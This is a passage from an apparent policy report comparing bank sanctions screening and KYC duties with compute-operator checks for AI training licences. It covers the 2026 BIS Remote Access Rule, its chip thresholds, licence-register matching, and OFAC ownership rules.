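Faulty screening software is the most obvious problem. An operator may fail to load a list of revoked licences, just as a bank may fail to load a new sanctions list. An operator could also undercount computation after buying faster chips. If the new chips are twice as fast, each chip-day provides twice as much computation, so a hold that still uses the old chip-day limit will let through orders that are too large.

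OFAC has also penalised companies that didn't find out enough about their customers' ownership, location, business partners or transactions. A compute operator needs most of the same facts, and needs to know how the customer intends to use the chips.

OFAC also blames decentralised compliance, in which decision-makers sit in different offices and have no formal way to refer a risky customer to someone more senior. Suppose an operator's offices in Dublin and Singapore each approve an order for 80,000 chip-days from the same developer. Each order is under the limit of 116,000, but together they total 160,000. If neither office can see the other's orders, the operator will miss a possible frontier training run even though both offices followed the rules.

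The fourth involves overseas subsidiaries. OFAC has penalised US companies whose staff referred business to a foreign office, or approved its deals, when sanctions forbade the dealings. An American sales manager could similarly turn down an unlicensed developer and pass the developer's details to a subsidiary in a country outside the licensing agreement. To stop such referrals, an AI licensing law would have to forbid them explicitly.

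The other six root causes are less useful as a guide to compute. Any regulated company can lack a formal program, misread the rules, or employ a manager who arranges violations and hides them. Two others depend on goods or money crossing borders. Foreign companies have bought American products to resell to sanctioned countries, and they have sent payments for forbidden deals through US banks. But an operator that rents out chips ships nothing to the customer, and a developer can pay a foreign operator without using an American bank, so US authorities couldn't count on the banking system to give them jurisdiction over every foreign training run.

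The last is the use of unusual payment or commercial practices to hide a forbidden deal. OFAC says companies are best placed to judge what is normal in their own industry. Judging this is easier for a bank that handles a million payments than for an operator that receives a few very large orders, each with its own terms.

### Programs that fail anyway

The main objection to judging companies by their compliance programs is that an operator could have the officer, the ratings, the hold, the auditors and the training, and still rent 50,000 chips to an unlicensed developer. OFAC's own cases support this objection. In some, managers at foreign subsidiaries arranged forbidden deals although the American parent had a full compliance program, and some managers hid what they were doing from compliance staff. Karp and colleagues describe a case from early 2019 in which OFAC put sanctions on the former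 managing director of one such subsidiary on the same day it announced a related settlement with a US company.

Banks provide more examples, mainly from money-laundering monitoring, for which US law does require a program. In 2024 the OCC, the federal regulator of national banks, found faults in almost every part of TD Bank's program, including risk assessment, internal controls, independent testing and training. It also found long-standing, systemic breakdowns in how the bank monitored transactions. The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.

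The law firm Willkie (2026) describes another OCC case, against a bank whose payment business had grown significantly since 2020 without adequate controls. The OCC also found weak independent testing at this bank, as well as weak staffing. Compute operators could easily make the same mistake if they add data centers faster than they hire people to check customers. In July 2026 the OCC issued an order against a bank that had already consented to a cease-and-desist order. According to Orrick (2026), the new order requires stronger independent testing, a compliance officer with full autonomy over the program, and better sanctions screening.

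These cases show that a bank can have people assigned to test its program and still go wrong for years. They don't show how often this happens, since regulators publish orders only against banks with serious problems. They also don't show that independent testing is useless, because the testing at TD Bank and at the bank Willkie describes was itself poor.

The OCC made its findings as an outside regulator with the power to examine the banks. The Framework doesn't provide for regular examinations like these, which works for US banks only because their own regulators already examine them. Karp and colleagues note that the Framework largely matches what those regulators expect. Bank regulators don't examine compute operators, so a government that asked operators only for the five components would be relying on auditors the operators employed or hired. The authority that issues AI licences would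 need the power to inspect operators and to place its own test orders without telling them first.

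## What customer checks have been proposed for compute operators, and which are now law?

US law now requires some data centers to identify their customers and those customers' owners, in order to keep companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries from accessing advanced American chips. The researchers who first developed customer checks for compute had a broader aim.

### A bank's checks, applied to chips

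Egan and Heim built their 2023 scheme on the bank's KYC duty. The US government would set a threshold of computing power, high enough to leave most cloud customers alone, and would revise it as the technology changed. For customers above the threshold, an operator would:

- verify who the customer is and who its beneficial owners are
- monitor how much computing power the customer uses
- keep records and report high-risk customers to the government

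The new company described earlier wanted 4,000 chips and wouldn't say who owned it. If its order were above the threshold, the operator would have to insist on knowing the owners. If the company still refused, the operator would probably report it to officials, who would decide what to do. This is closer to money-laundering monitoring than to sanctions screening, because the operator reports a suspicion. Checking an AI licence would take less judgement, at least for a customer that admits it is training a large model.

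Egan and Heim also thought rented computing power was easier to control than chips. An exporter can't easily get a chip back after selling it, but an operator can limit how many chips a customer rents and cut the customer off at any time. They wanted other countries to adopt similar checks, since a developer refused by an American operator could otherwise go to a foreign one.

In 2024, Heim and a larger group of co-authors proposed more duties for operators in *Governing Through the Cloud*, which describes four roles. As a securer, an operator protects AI models and its own data centers from theft and attack. As a record keeper, it holds customer information that a government may need. As a verifier, it checks whether customers are doing what they say, and as an enforcer, it refuses or cuts off customers who break the rules.

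A bank that screens payments mostly keeps records and enforces rules. It verifies its customers' identities, but for most payments it doesn't need to verify what the money is for. An operator checking AI licences would also have to verify what a developer was using its chips for, because the developer might lie. Heim and his co-authors argued that operators could often tell training from inference, and estimate the amount of computation, from data they mostly already have, without reading a customer's code. That would let an operator catch a false statement after the work had started.

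### American rules before November 2026

The Commerce Department took up part of the KYC idea in January 2024, when it proposed that US cloud companies identify their foreign customers and those customers' beneficial owners. The companies would also have had to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model capable of helping with malicious cyber activity. For these reports, as Allison and Triolo pointed out, they would have had to rely on what customers told them. Neither requirement would have applied to American developers.

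The proposal was based on two executive orders, one from 2021 on identifying cloud customers and one from 2023 on AI. Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. The 2021 order could still support the identity checks, but it is unclear whether Commerce plans to finalise them.

Meanwhile, the government was trying to control chips through export law. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions, including for small orders. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It also issued guidance warning companies that they might need a licence to supply chips for training Chinese companies' models if they knew the models would serve military intelligence or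 weapons of mass destruction.

This left ordinary commercial renting in doubt. Chinese companies couldn't lawfully buy the most advanced chips but could apparently rent them in other countries, according to a law-firm article in the National Law Review (2026). Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips. About a year after the May 2025 announcement, Commerce said it would enforce licence requirements for chips going to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reported that Commerce did not tell data centers to stop using the chips they already had.

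In January 2026, BIS relaxed its policy on some direct sales to China. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review of licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the conditions include that a laboratory in the United States must test samples of the chips and that shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships to American customers. They also cover the buyer's KYC procedures for keeping unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

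This made a Chinese buyer responsible for checking its own remote users. The arrangement may never have been tested in practice. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026, but that none had shipped by then, and that Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China.

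In January 2026 the US House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit power to regulate remote access to controlled technology (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). In June two members of the House introduced the Cloud Security Act. IANS's *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026) reports that it would let cloud companies tell Commerce about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. Reporting would be voluntary, whereas American banks must report suspected money laundering.

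| Measure | Check on customers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Egan and Heim's scheme (2023) | Identity, owners and usage, with reports on high-risk customers | Researchers' proposal |
| Commerce's cloud proposal (2024) | Identity of foreign customers, with reports on some of their training runs | No final rule known |
| BIS guidance (May 2025) | Signs of training for Chinese companies with military or weapons uses | Guidance |
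| Chip-export rule (January 2026) | Chinese buyer's procedures against unauthorised remote access | Final rule |
| Remote Access Security Act | None set directly, but BIS could regulate remote access | Passed by the House, not law |
| Cloud Security Act (June 2026) | Voluntary reports of suspected misuse | Bill |
| Remote Access Rule (November 2026) | Headquarters, parent companies, ownership and control | In force, open for comment |

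### The rule follows the chip

BIS released the Remote Access Rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS says the rule was written by and at the direction of the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that agencies disagreed about whether to issue the rule. The press release doesn't mention OFAC, which is part of the Treasury.

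The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a company to have a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data center if the company knows that the data center provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to companies from the listed countries. The same requirement applies to servers that contain the chips and to related software and technology.

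A foreign operator can avoid American banks, but the Remote Access Rule can still apply to it because of the chips it uses. American export law covers many advanced chips made abroad with US technology, even after they are built into foreign servers. A data center in Malaysia may therefore need the US government's permission to serve a Chinese customer, even if no American is involved in the rental.

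### How much is 12,000,000 TPP?

The rule applies when a data center provides more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP to companies from the listed countries. TPP is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 15,832. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 758 H100s.

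The National Law Review article puts the threshold at 758 H100s (95 servers with eight chips each) or 223 of the newer, faster B300s. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive more than twice as much computing power each year without a licence.

A cluster of 758 H100s is small for frontier training. An H100 is about as fast as the chip assumed in the earlier calculations, so at 40 percent utilization, 758 of them would take a little over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. BIS wanted to restrict running advanced models as well as training them, which may help explain the low figure.

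TPP measures the speed available to a customer but not how long the customer uses it. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s, stay below the threshold, and pass 10^25 FLOP after about 14 months. If it rented 1,000 H100s for a month to run a chatbot, it would exceed the threshold without training anything.

By WilmerHale's description, the total seems to include all of a data center's customers from the listed countries. By that count, five Chinese companies with 160 H100s each would put the data center over the threshold with 800 chips, although none of them comes close on its own. A bank can check each customer separately, but a data center operator would need to keep a running total for the whole group.

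The rule also adds up computing power across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and work as a single pool. An operator with 400 H100s serving Chinese companies in Malaysia and another 400 in Thailand is over the threshold if the two sites are linked. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the chips that serve these customers from the rest. The threshold doesn't seem to combine the sites of unconnected operators, so a Chinese company might still rent 700 chips from each of several operators.

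### Which companies does the rule cover?

The list consists of Macau and the 22 countries under US arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran. The rule covers a company if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. It therefore covers a Chinese group's subsidiary in Singapore, but not a London start-up with no such parent, even if its founder is a Chinese citizen.

Operators must check whether people or companies from the listed places directly or indirectly own or control any customer, as well as checking headquarters and parent companies. BIS wants to stop companies from escaping the rule through restructurings and spin-offs. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule can also apply when a customer from elsewhere trains models for a Chinese company, so the operator may have to ask whom its customers are working for.

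### What a chip seller has to know

BIS requires a licence under this rule only if the company has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, whereas OFAC can penalise a company that acted unknowingly. Export law defines "knowledge" broadly to include awareness that something is highly probable.

Suppose a Taiwanese server maker wants to sell 5,000 H100s to a data center in Norway. To show that it has no knowledge of a forbidden use, it has to ask how the data center checks its customers and keep records of the answer. If the data center says all its customers are Norwegian and has evidence for it, this part of the rule probably doesn't require a licence for the sale.

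If the data center won't or can't answer, that is a red flag. BIS will presume that the seller has knowledge unless the seller resolves the red flag before proceeding. This gives a foreign data center a strong commercial reason to check its customers even if its own government doesn't require it, because sellers may otherwise refuse to supply it with chips.

When a sale doesn't need a licence, the seller still has to warn the buyer that a later change of use might require one. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the seller must specify that the party that uses or transfers the chips for the restricted purpose would have to obtain the licence. BIS can also notify a company that it needs a licence for specified chips and destinations, in which case BIS doesn't have to prove what the company knew about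 its customers.

Another part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. (Holland & Knight adds the United Arab Emirates, which BIS's summary doesn't include.) The five-country requirement doesn't apply to recipients with an American headquarters or ultimate parent if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. According to another National Law Review (2026) article, the reports must identify the parties and their ultimate parents, the destination, the product, the quantity and the TPP.

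An authority enforcing AI licences could use similar reports to learn where large clusters are. But the reports would cover only what suppliers had delivered, so the authority would still have to ask operators what the chips were being used for.

### A new customer after the chips arrive

The rule continues to apply after the sale. Suppose the Norwegian data center has had its 5,000 H100s for a year and now wants to rent 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. BIS treats the change to a restricted use as a new transfer even though the chips stay where they are, so the data center needs a licence. It needs one even if it had no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale finds no exception for foreign data centers run by American companies.

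BIS will review applications case by case, and the usual exceptions to export licensing don't apply. The data center operator has to get permission before serving the customer, much as it would under an AI licensing system. But here the operator holds the licence itself, whereas the developer would hold an AI licence and the operator would have to check it.

Data centers already providing this much computing power to companies from the listed countries have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". WilmerHale points out that the rule doesn't specify which existing prohibition these licences would lift. The rule also doesn't define the "significant" amount of computing power that requires a licence, although BIS seems to mean the 12,000,000 TPP threshold.

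The restrictions could be severe for a business that needs new chips every few years. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-center company, and six other Southeast Asian companies to its Entity List, which names parties that need a licence to receive American exports. Megaspeed had faced allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China.

### Recommendation systems and American data centers

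The rule makes an exception for computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products on a shopping site. The exporter has to report the arrangement to BIS. The exception doesn't cover systems that generate new content, so a Chinese shopping site would lose it if its recommender system also wrote product descriptions.

To apply this exception, someone has to know what the customer is doing with the chips as well as who the customer is. The operator could see from the customer's website that it recommends products, but would find it harder to confirm that the chips did nothing else. An operator asked to rule out frontier training would have a similar problem.

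A larger gap concerns data centers inside the United States. The new control applies to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, and a chip installed in Texas has not been exported. According to the National Law Review article on the 758-chip threshold, the rule's text doesn't cover computing power rented from American data centers. A Chinese company that can't rent 1,000 H100s in Norway without a licence might therefore be able to rent them in Texas, if no sanctions or other export rules prevent it. Commerce's 2024 proposal would at least have required American cloud companies to identify such a customer.

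### The same orders under an AI licence

The Remote Access Rule restricts access according to where a company or its ultimate parent is headquartered, and does not license training runs. The table compares it with a proposed AI licence for training runs above 10^25 FLOP. The customers in the table are invented, and none is on a sanctions list.

| Customer and order | Licence under the Remote Access Rule? | AI licence? |
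|---|---|---|
| American developer, 50,000 H100s in Norway for 60 days, to train a new model | No | Yes |
| Chinese games company, 1,000 H100s in Norway for 30 days, to run a chatbot | Yes | No |
| Chinese developer, 50,000 H100s in Texas for 60 days, to train a new model | No | Yes |
| Chinese shopping site, 1,000 H100s in Norway for 30 days, only to recommend products | No, if the exporter reports it | No |

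The two systems give different results for the first three customers. BIS might consider how dangerous a particular model is when it reviews an application, but the American developer never has to apply.

An AI licensing system could still reuse some of the work done to comply with the rule. Data centers that comply will know more about who owns their customers, and chip sellers will be used to asking for proof. In the terms of *Governing Through the Cloud*, the rule makes operators record keepers, enforcers, and verifiers of ownership. It gives them little reason to verify what a customer is computing, apart from the exception for recommendation systems.

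### Can BIS regulate rented computing power?

BIS used to say that export rules didn't cover providing computing power over a network. It said so in a January 2009 opinion and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS reasoned that the provider doesn't send the customer any goods, software or technology. Cloud companies have built their compliance systems on that advice.

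BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. WilmerHale finds it notable that BIS went ahead without one, and says it is unclear whether BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". Sending advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies already required a licence, and BIS presents the rule as a way to stop those companies from getting the same computing power remotely. The argument seems strongest for new sales, because the seller is exporting a chip and BIS can attach conditions to its use. It looks weaker when a data center that already has its chips takes on a Chinese customer. BIS then has to treat a new rental contract as a transfer of the hardware, which comes close to regulating the service it had said was outside its rules.

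### BIS's new reading of a 2023 rule

BIS also claims that some of these rentals were already illegal. An October 2023 rule requires a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another listed place. BIS now says the rule has always covered chips sent to someone else's data center if such an entity was the main remote user, with more than half of the total computing power.

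Under this reading, a foreign data center with 10,000 H100s might fall under either rule:

- If it was built to give a Chinese company 6,000 of the chips, the exporter has needed a licence since 2023.
- If the Chinese company uses only 3,000, the 2023 rule doesn't apply, but the new threshold does.

A data center with 600 chips, 400 of them for a Chinese company, would be below the new threshold but could still fall under the older rule. So the new rule would add something even if BIS were right about the old one.

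Several law firms are sceptical of BIS's statements about past arrangements, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable". The National Law Review article that calculated the 758-chip threshold notes that the 2023 rule didn't expressly mention rented computing power. Wiley writes that export controls did not bar data centers from providing remote access before November 2026. BIS's earlier opinions and its support for new legislation also make it hard to believe that companies should have understood the 2023 rule as BIS now does.

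BIS nevertheless says that companies in violation "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". A company that discloses may be admitting to something that wasn't illegal, but if it stays silent and BIS turns out to be right, it may face a larger penalty. A government introducing AI licences could avoid this problem by specifying from the start whether the licence requirement covers rented chips, and from what date.

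BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up linked data centers to be key issues. Congress may act sooner. Lawmakers want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One proposal under discussion, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban both sales of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. Lau and colleagues report that the Republican House speaker and the House Democratic leader both support including chip restrictions in the final bill.

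## Can a system built to catch listed names enforce a rule that forbids everything unlicensed?

The SDN List and the Remote Access Rule both single out certain customers, and a company may serve everyone else without asking permission. An AI licence would instead belong to a default-deny rule, which forbids an activity to everyone except named licence holders. A compute operator could enforce such a rule with many of the screening tools banks use, but the same mistakes would have different effects.

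### Missing entries

A bank that hasn't loaded the latest additions to a sanctions list can let a forbidden payment through, whereas an operator that hasn't loaded the latest additions to a register of licences turns away a developer that has permission. If the missing updates are removals, the bank blocks a payment that is now allowed, and the operator can accept a developer that has lost its licence.

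| Missing from the company's copy | Sanctions list | Licence register |
|---|---|---|
| A new entry | A forbidden payment goes through | The operator refuses a lawful run |
| A removal | The bank stops a lawful payment | A run goes ahead on a revoked licence |

A licensed developer that gets refused will complain the same day, because 50,000 chips at $2 per chip per hour cost $2.4 million a day. Nobody is likely to complain about a job run under a revoked licence. An operator's auditors should therefore spend more time testing revocations than new licences.

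Fuzzy matching is also riskier with licences than with sanctions lists. A bank accepts loose matches as a precaution, since a match only leads to a review, but an operator would treat a match as permission to train. NVC International scored 94 out of 100 against NPC International, so an operator that accepted any score above 90 would let one company use the other's licence to train a model.

The two systems also give customers different reasons to lie. A company on the SDN List may disguise its name or its owners, whereas a developer with a licence wants the operator to find it in the register. An unlicensed developer can use its real name and say that its job doesn't need a licence.

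### A licensed company and an unlicensed run

If a company is on the SDN List, a bank has to stop its $40 freight payment as well as its large payments, but an AI licence would cover only one training run. A developer might have a licence for a run in Norway and start a second, unlicensed run in Malaysia. An operator that only kept a list of licensed companies would allow both.

OFAC's specific licences are similarly narrow. OFAC tells applicants that a specific licence isn't transferable and is limited to specific facts and circumstances.

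A government could license developers instead of individual training runs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists refusing customers who lack a developer's licence as one option for operators. A developer's licence would be easier to check than a licence for each run, but the authority would approve a company before knowing what it planned to train.

### Thirty large orders among 200,000 customers

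Suppose an operator has 200,000 customers, and 30 of them want more than 116,000 chip-days each, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP if the chips run at full capacity. The operator still has to meet its ordinary sanctions duty for all 200,000. For licence checks, it starts with those 30, and one employee could look up their licence numbers in a morning.

In 2023, Egan and Heim suggested starting with a threshold near the computation used to train models such as GPT-4, which would have covered only a handful of models at the time. They expected more developers to cross it as training runs grew.

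Now suppose 12 of the 30 customers say they are training large models and produce valid licences. The other 18 say they are running existing models or training many small ones. The operator can't work out what to do with these 18 from a default-deny rule alone, because the rule forbids only unlicensed frontier training and the operator doesn't know whether they are doing any.

A developer could also hide among the remaining 199,970 customers by opening 100 accounts and renting 97 chips on each for 30 days. At 40 percent utilisation, the chips would together reach 10^25 FLOP, although each order would be about the size of a university laboratory's. Slow connections between the chips used to make such splitting impractical. But Al Ramiah and colleagues cite 2025 DeepMind research in which models trained across separate groups of chips achieved comparable results with about a hundredth of the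 bandwidth previously needed.

For the 18 large customers, the law could presume that any order above the threshold is a frontier training run unless the customer shows otherwise. Heim and colleagues describe a similar arrangement in which a developer gives the operator evidence that it trained several small models instead of one large one, and the operator compares that evidence with actual usage.

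A customer whose work is secret would find it harder to give such evidence. Egan and Heim point out that some operators design their services so that they can't see the customer's data. The presumption also wouldn't catch the 100 small accounts, because the operator would first have to discover that they belonged together.

### How banks check licences

Banks already enforce a default-deny rule when a US embargo covers a whole country or region. In October 2026, OFAC identified Cuba, Iran, North Korea, and the Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk regions of Ukraine as under such broad sanctions. Most payments involving these places need a licence or an exemption, even if no party is on a sanctions list.

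Suppose the pump dealer in Ohio has a specific licence to sell 40 pumps to a waterworks in Crimea until 30 June. The bank screens the names and finds no match, then compares the payment with the licence. If the invoice is for 60 pumps, or the waterworks' payment arrives on 3 July, the licence doesn't cover the payment and the bank should reject it. OFAC (2026) recommends applying for a renewal at least 60 days before a licence expires to avoid a gap in coverage.

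A general licence has no named holder to look up. FFIEC says the bank should verify that the payment meets the licence's criteria before processing it.

A bank that keeps copies of its customers' specific licences can also tell other banks handling the same payment whether a licence is valid, according to *Sound Banking Guidance* on the website of the NIGC, the US regulator of tribal casinos. If a bank can't tell whether a licence covers a payment, it should ask OFAC.

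For certain general licences, OFAC lets banks rely on the information they already have in the ordinary course of business, unless they know or have reason to know that the payment falls outside the licence. *OFAC Russia FAQ 979*, a commentary on OFAC's guidance, quotes a similar rule that lets banks rely on the sender for remittances to or from Iran.

A bank can check a licence only if it realises the payment needs one. Amazon's software didn't flag "Yalta, Krimea", so the order went through without anyone asking whether it was allowed. Banks and shops at least have addresses to search, but an order for chips may contain nothing comparable to show that the customer plans to train a model.

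### What would the operator compare?

If a developer produced an AI licence and the operator confirmed that it was genuine, the operator would then compare at least five fields on the licence with the order.

| Field | What the operator compares | An order it should refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The customer's verified legal identity | A sister company uses the developer's licence |
| Run | The developer's description of the work | The licence is for a different model |
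| Compute ceiling | The computation ordered and the amount left on the licence | The order exceeds what is left |
| Site | The location of the chips | The chips are in Malaysia and the licence is for Norway |
| Dates | The start and end of the work | The last week falls after the licence expires |

The holder, site and dates are fairly simple to check. Checking the compute ceiling takes some arithmetic. Suppose the licence allows 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP and the developer orders 50,000 chips for 60 days. With the chips assumed earlier, the order comes to about 10^26 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation, which is within the limit, and about 2.6 × 10^26 at full utilisation, which is well over it. The developer would exceed its licence if utilisation averaged more than about 58 percent.

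The operator can't know the utilisation in advance. If it assumes full capacity, it will refuse developers who would have stayed within their limits. It could instead accept the order, measure the computation during the run, and be required to stop the run at the limit.

The developer might also show the same licence to two operators. Each would see a valid licence and an order within the ceiling, so the developer could use twice the permitted amount. The register would therefore need to keep a running balance of the compute left on each licence. If the first operator reserved 10^26 FLOP, the second would see only 5 × 10^25 left. A licence that named a single data center would mostly avoid the problem, but a large run may need several.

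The run is the hardest field to check, because two different models can need the same chips for the same number of days. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that operators couldn't verify details of a customer's code or training data without seeing them. So the operator would probably have to ask the customer for a signed statement that the work was the licensed run. NIGC's guidance recommends a similar statement for payments under a general licence, and sometimes for payments under a specific one.

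OFAC's "reason to know" standard could then determine who is responsible if the statement is false. The operator wouldn't be liable for a well-hidden lie, but it would be if its own engineers had seen evidence of a different run. The operator should still ask more questions than a bank would about a family remittance, because an order like this is worth $144 million and such orders are very rare.

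When the operator refuses an order, it could report which field didn't match. An expired licence is probably an oversight, while a licence for a different model may be an attempt to cheat. OFAC expects a report on a rejected payment to include the date, the legal basis for the rejection and any relevant documents, but it generally doesn't expect the bank to ask the other party for information just to complete the report.

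### General licences for exempt work

Some very large jobs don't train frontier models, and an authority might not want to examine each one. It could copy OFAC's general licences, which need no application. A general AI licence could cover, for example, running existing models or scientific simulations such as weather forecasts.

OFAC's policy is not to grant a specific licence for something a general licence already covers, according to FindLaw's copy of its licensing regulation. This saves work for both OFAC and applicants. An AI authority with the same policy could concentrate on the few runs that need individual review.

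The authority could also leave such work outside the law, but then it would have no conditions to enforce. OFAC's system has both options. Congress exempts some transactions by statute, while OFAC writes the general licences and sets their terms, which sometimes require users to file reports.

An AI authority could require customers running large-scale inference to register before they start, describe the model they are running, and let the operator report their total computation each month. The 18 customers in the earlier example who said they weren't training a large model would then have to put their claims on record. The operator could compare each month's usage with the description and question any large difference.

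A dishonest developer could claim whichever exemption is easiest to claim. An operator can look up the number of a specific licence, but has to rely on facts supplied by the customer to tell whether a general licence applies. An exemption for inference would be especially attractive, because inference can use as many chips as training and may continue for years. A broad exemption with no reporting would therefore undo much of the licensing rule.

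### When the register is unavailable

A bank that loses its connection to OFAC's website can keep screening against the last list it downloaded. The list may be a few hours old, but most of the names will still be correct. An operator could also keep a copy of the licence register, but if a developer presents a licence issued that morning, the copy won't include it.

For a new run, the operator should wait, as OFAC tells banks to do while they investigate a possible match. Developers plan frontier runs well ahead, so a delay of a few hours would usually do little harm. The authority could shorten the delay by giving each developer a digitally signed licence that operators can check offline, although this check wouldn't show whether the authority had since revoked the licence.

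During an outage, the authority might let runs that have already started continue for, say, 72 hours on the last confirmed information, because the operator has already checked the licence and stopping 50,000 chips would be expensive. After that, the operator would need confirmation by another route, such as a telephone call to a duty officer. Without a limit, a developer that expected to lose its licence would benefit from a long outage.

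Al Ramiah and colleagues propose building the check into the chips. Each chip could perform a fixed amount of computation, after which it would shut down or slow sharply unless its operator obtained a renewal. The authority could refuse renewals, and the chips wouldn't need a permanent internet connection. They compare this to Intel's practice of activating some processor features after sale. They estimate that a version using the chips' built-in software would need less than a year of further research, but warn that a well-resourced developer might tamper with it or forge a licence.

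Such chips would stop working only if the renewal service were down for a long time. Anyone who could keep it down that long, including the country that hosted it, could stop lawful training everywhere, so the service would be a tempting target.

The authority would also need a quick way to correct mistakes. If a bank blocks property because of mistaken identity, OFAC allows the bank to release it and file a report. OFAC also has a separate release procedure, but only the company that blocked the property can use it, so the owner has to persuade the bank to act. A developer whose licence is missing from the register should be able to ask the authority directly for a correction, since the operator can't correct the register.

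### Proposals for combining the two checks

Egan and Heim combine both kinds of check in one KYC process. Their suggested signs of a high-risk customer include appearing on the SDN List or the Commerce Department's Entity List. If safety practices for developers became mandatory, the operator could use the same process to confirm that a developer followed them before giving it access. Egan and Heim would start the process before a customer reached the threshold, so that the operator had time to finish.

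Heim and colleagues suggest something closer to a licence check, in which a government could require operators to withhold computing power for training runs above a threshold until the developer proved that it had notified the government or obtained approval. The requirement would also apply to companies that train models in their own data centers. Heim and colleagues present this as a conceptual model and say it needs further work, especially on international law.

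The 2025 plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, subtitled *Building the Pause Button*, connects KYC with both licences and sanctions. Only verified and approved users would get enough computing power to train frontier models. Operators would record what these users planned to do and log what they did. Governments could also require checks against OFAC's lists and the UN Security Council's consolidated list.

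There are good reasons to check both sanctions lists and licences. A licence check wouldn't stop a sanctioned weapons laboratory from renting 64 chips, because the order is far below the licensing threshold. Governments can list only the people and companies they already know about, so a sanctions check wouldn't stop an unknown start-up from training a frontier model on 50,000 chips. A licensing rule would cover that start-up even if it was founded last week.

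A licensed developer can also be sanctioned. It might receive a licence in March and be added to the SDN List in May. The register might still show the licence as valid, but an American operator would have to stop serving the developer unless OFAC authorised it to continue. The operator should therefore screen licence holders like any other customer and repeat the check during a long contract.

Combining licence checks with sanctions screening in an international agreement would be harder, because most sanctions lists are national. If the agreement required every operator to follow OFAC's lists, the United States could shut out another member's developers by adding their names. Heim and colleagues warn that an international system will last only if it addresses the concerns of non-US governments. The agreement could instead require checks against the licence register and the UN list, and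 leave national lists to national law. A Norwegian operator might then be free to accept a licensed developer that an American operator had to refuse.

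## How do sanctions rules decide who is behind a customer, and would they find who is behind a training run?

Checking a customer's name against a sanctions list or a licence register is of little use if the customer is a company somebody recently set up to hide behind. Sanctions law deals with this mainly through rules about who owns the company. Ownership is fairly easy to define but can be hard to prove. The owners of a company that rents chips may also have little to do with the model it trains.

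### Chains of ownership

The current version of OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, *Revised Guidance on Entities Owned by Persons* (August 2014), counts shares that blocked persons hold through other companies and adds up the shares of different blocked persons.

To apply the rule to a chain of companies, you start at the top and work down one company at a time. If blocked persons own half or more of a company, that company is blocked too, and its shareholdings count in full at the next step. Otherwise, it isn't blocked and its shareholdings don't count.

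In the table, X and Y are blocked persons and the companies are not on any list. The middle column shows the blocked persons' share of the last company's profits, calculated by multiplying the percentages along the chain.

| Ownership | Share of profits | Is the last company blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| X owns 50% of A, and A owns 50% of B | 25% | Yes |
| X owns 25% of A, and A owns all of B | 25% | No |
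| X and Y each own 25% of A | 50% | Yes |
| X owns 49% of A, and A owns all of B | 49% | No |
| X owns 50% of A, A owns 50% of B, and so on down to E | About 3% | Yes |

X's share of B's profits doesn't determine whether B is blocked. If X gets 25 percent, B can be blocked or unblocked, depending on how ownership is divided along the chain. Company E is blocked even though X gets only about 3 percent of its profits, because each company in the chain is blocked and owns half of the next.

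A blocked person who owns exactly 50 percent of a company can free it from the rule by selling a single share. OFAC therefore advises Americans to be cautious with companies in which blocked persons hold a large minority stake or have control by other means, because OFAC may list such companies later. Americans also may not deal with a blocked person through an intermediary, whoever owns the intermediary.

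### Ownership and control

Control alone doesn't normally make a company blocked under OFAC's rules, although it can under a few programs, such as the one on Cuba. Britain and the European Union count control as well as ownership.

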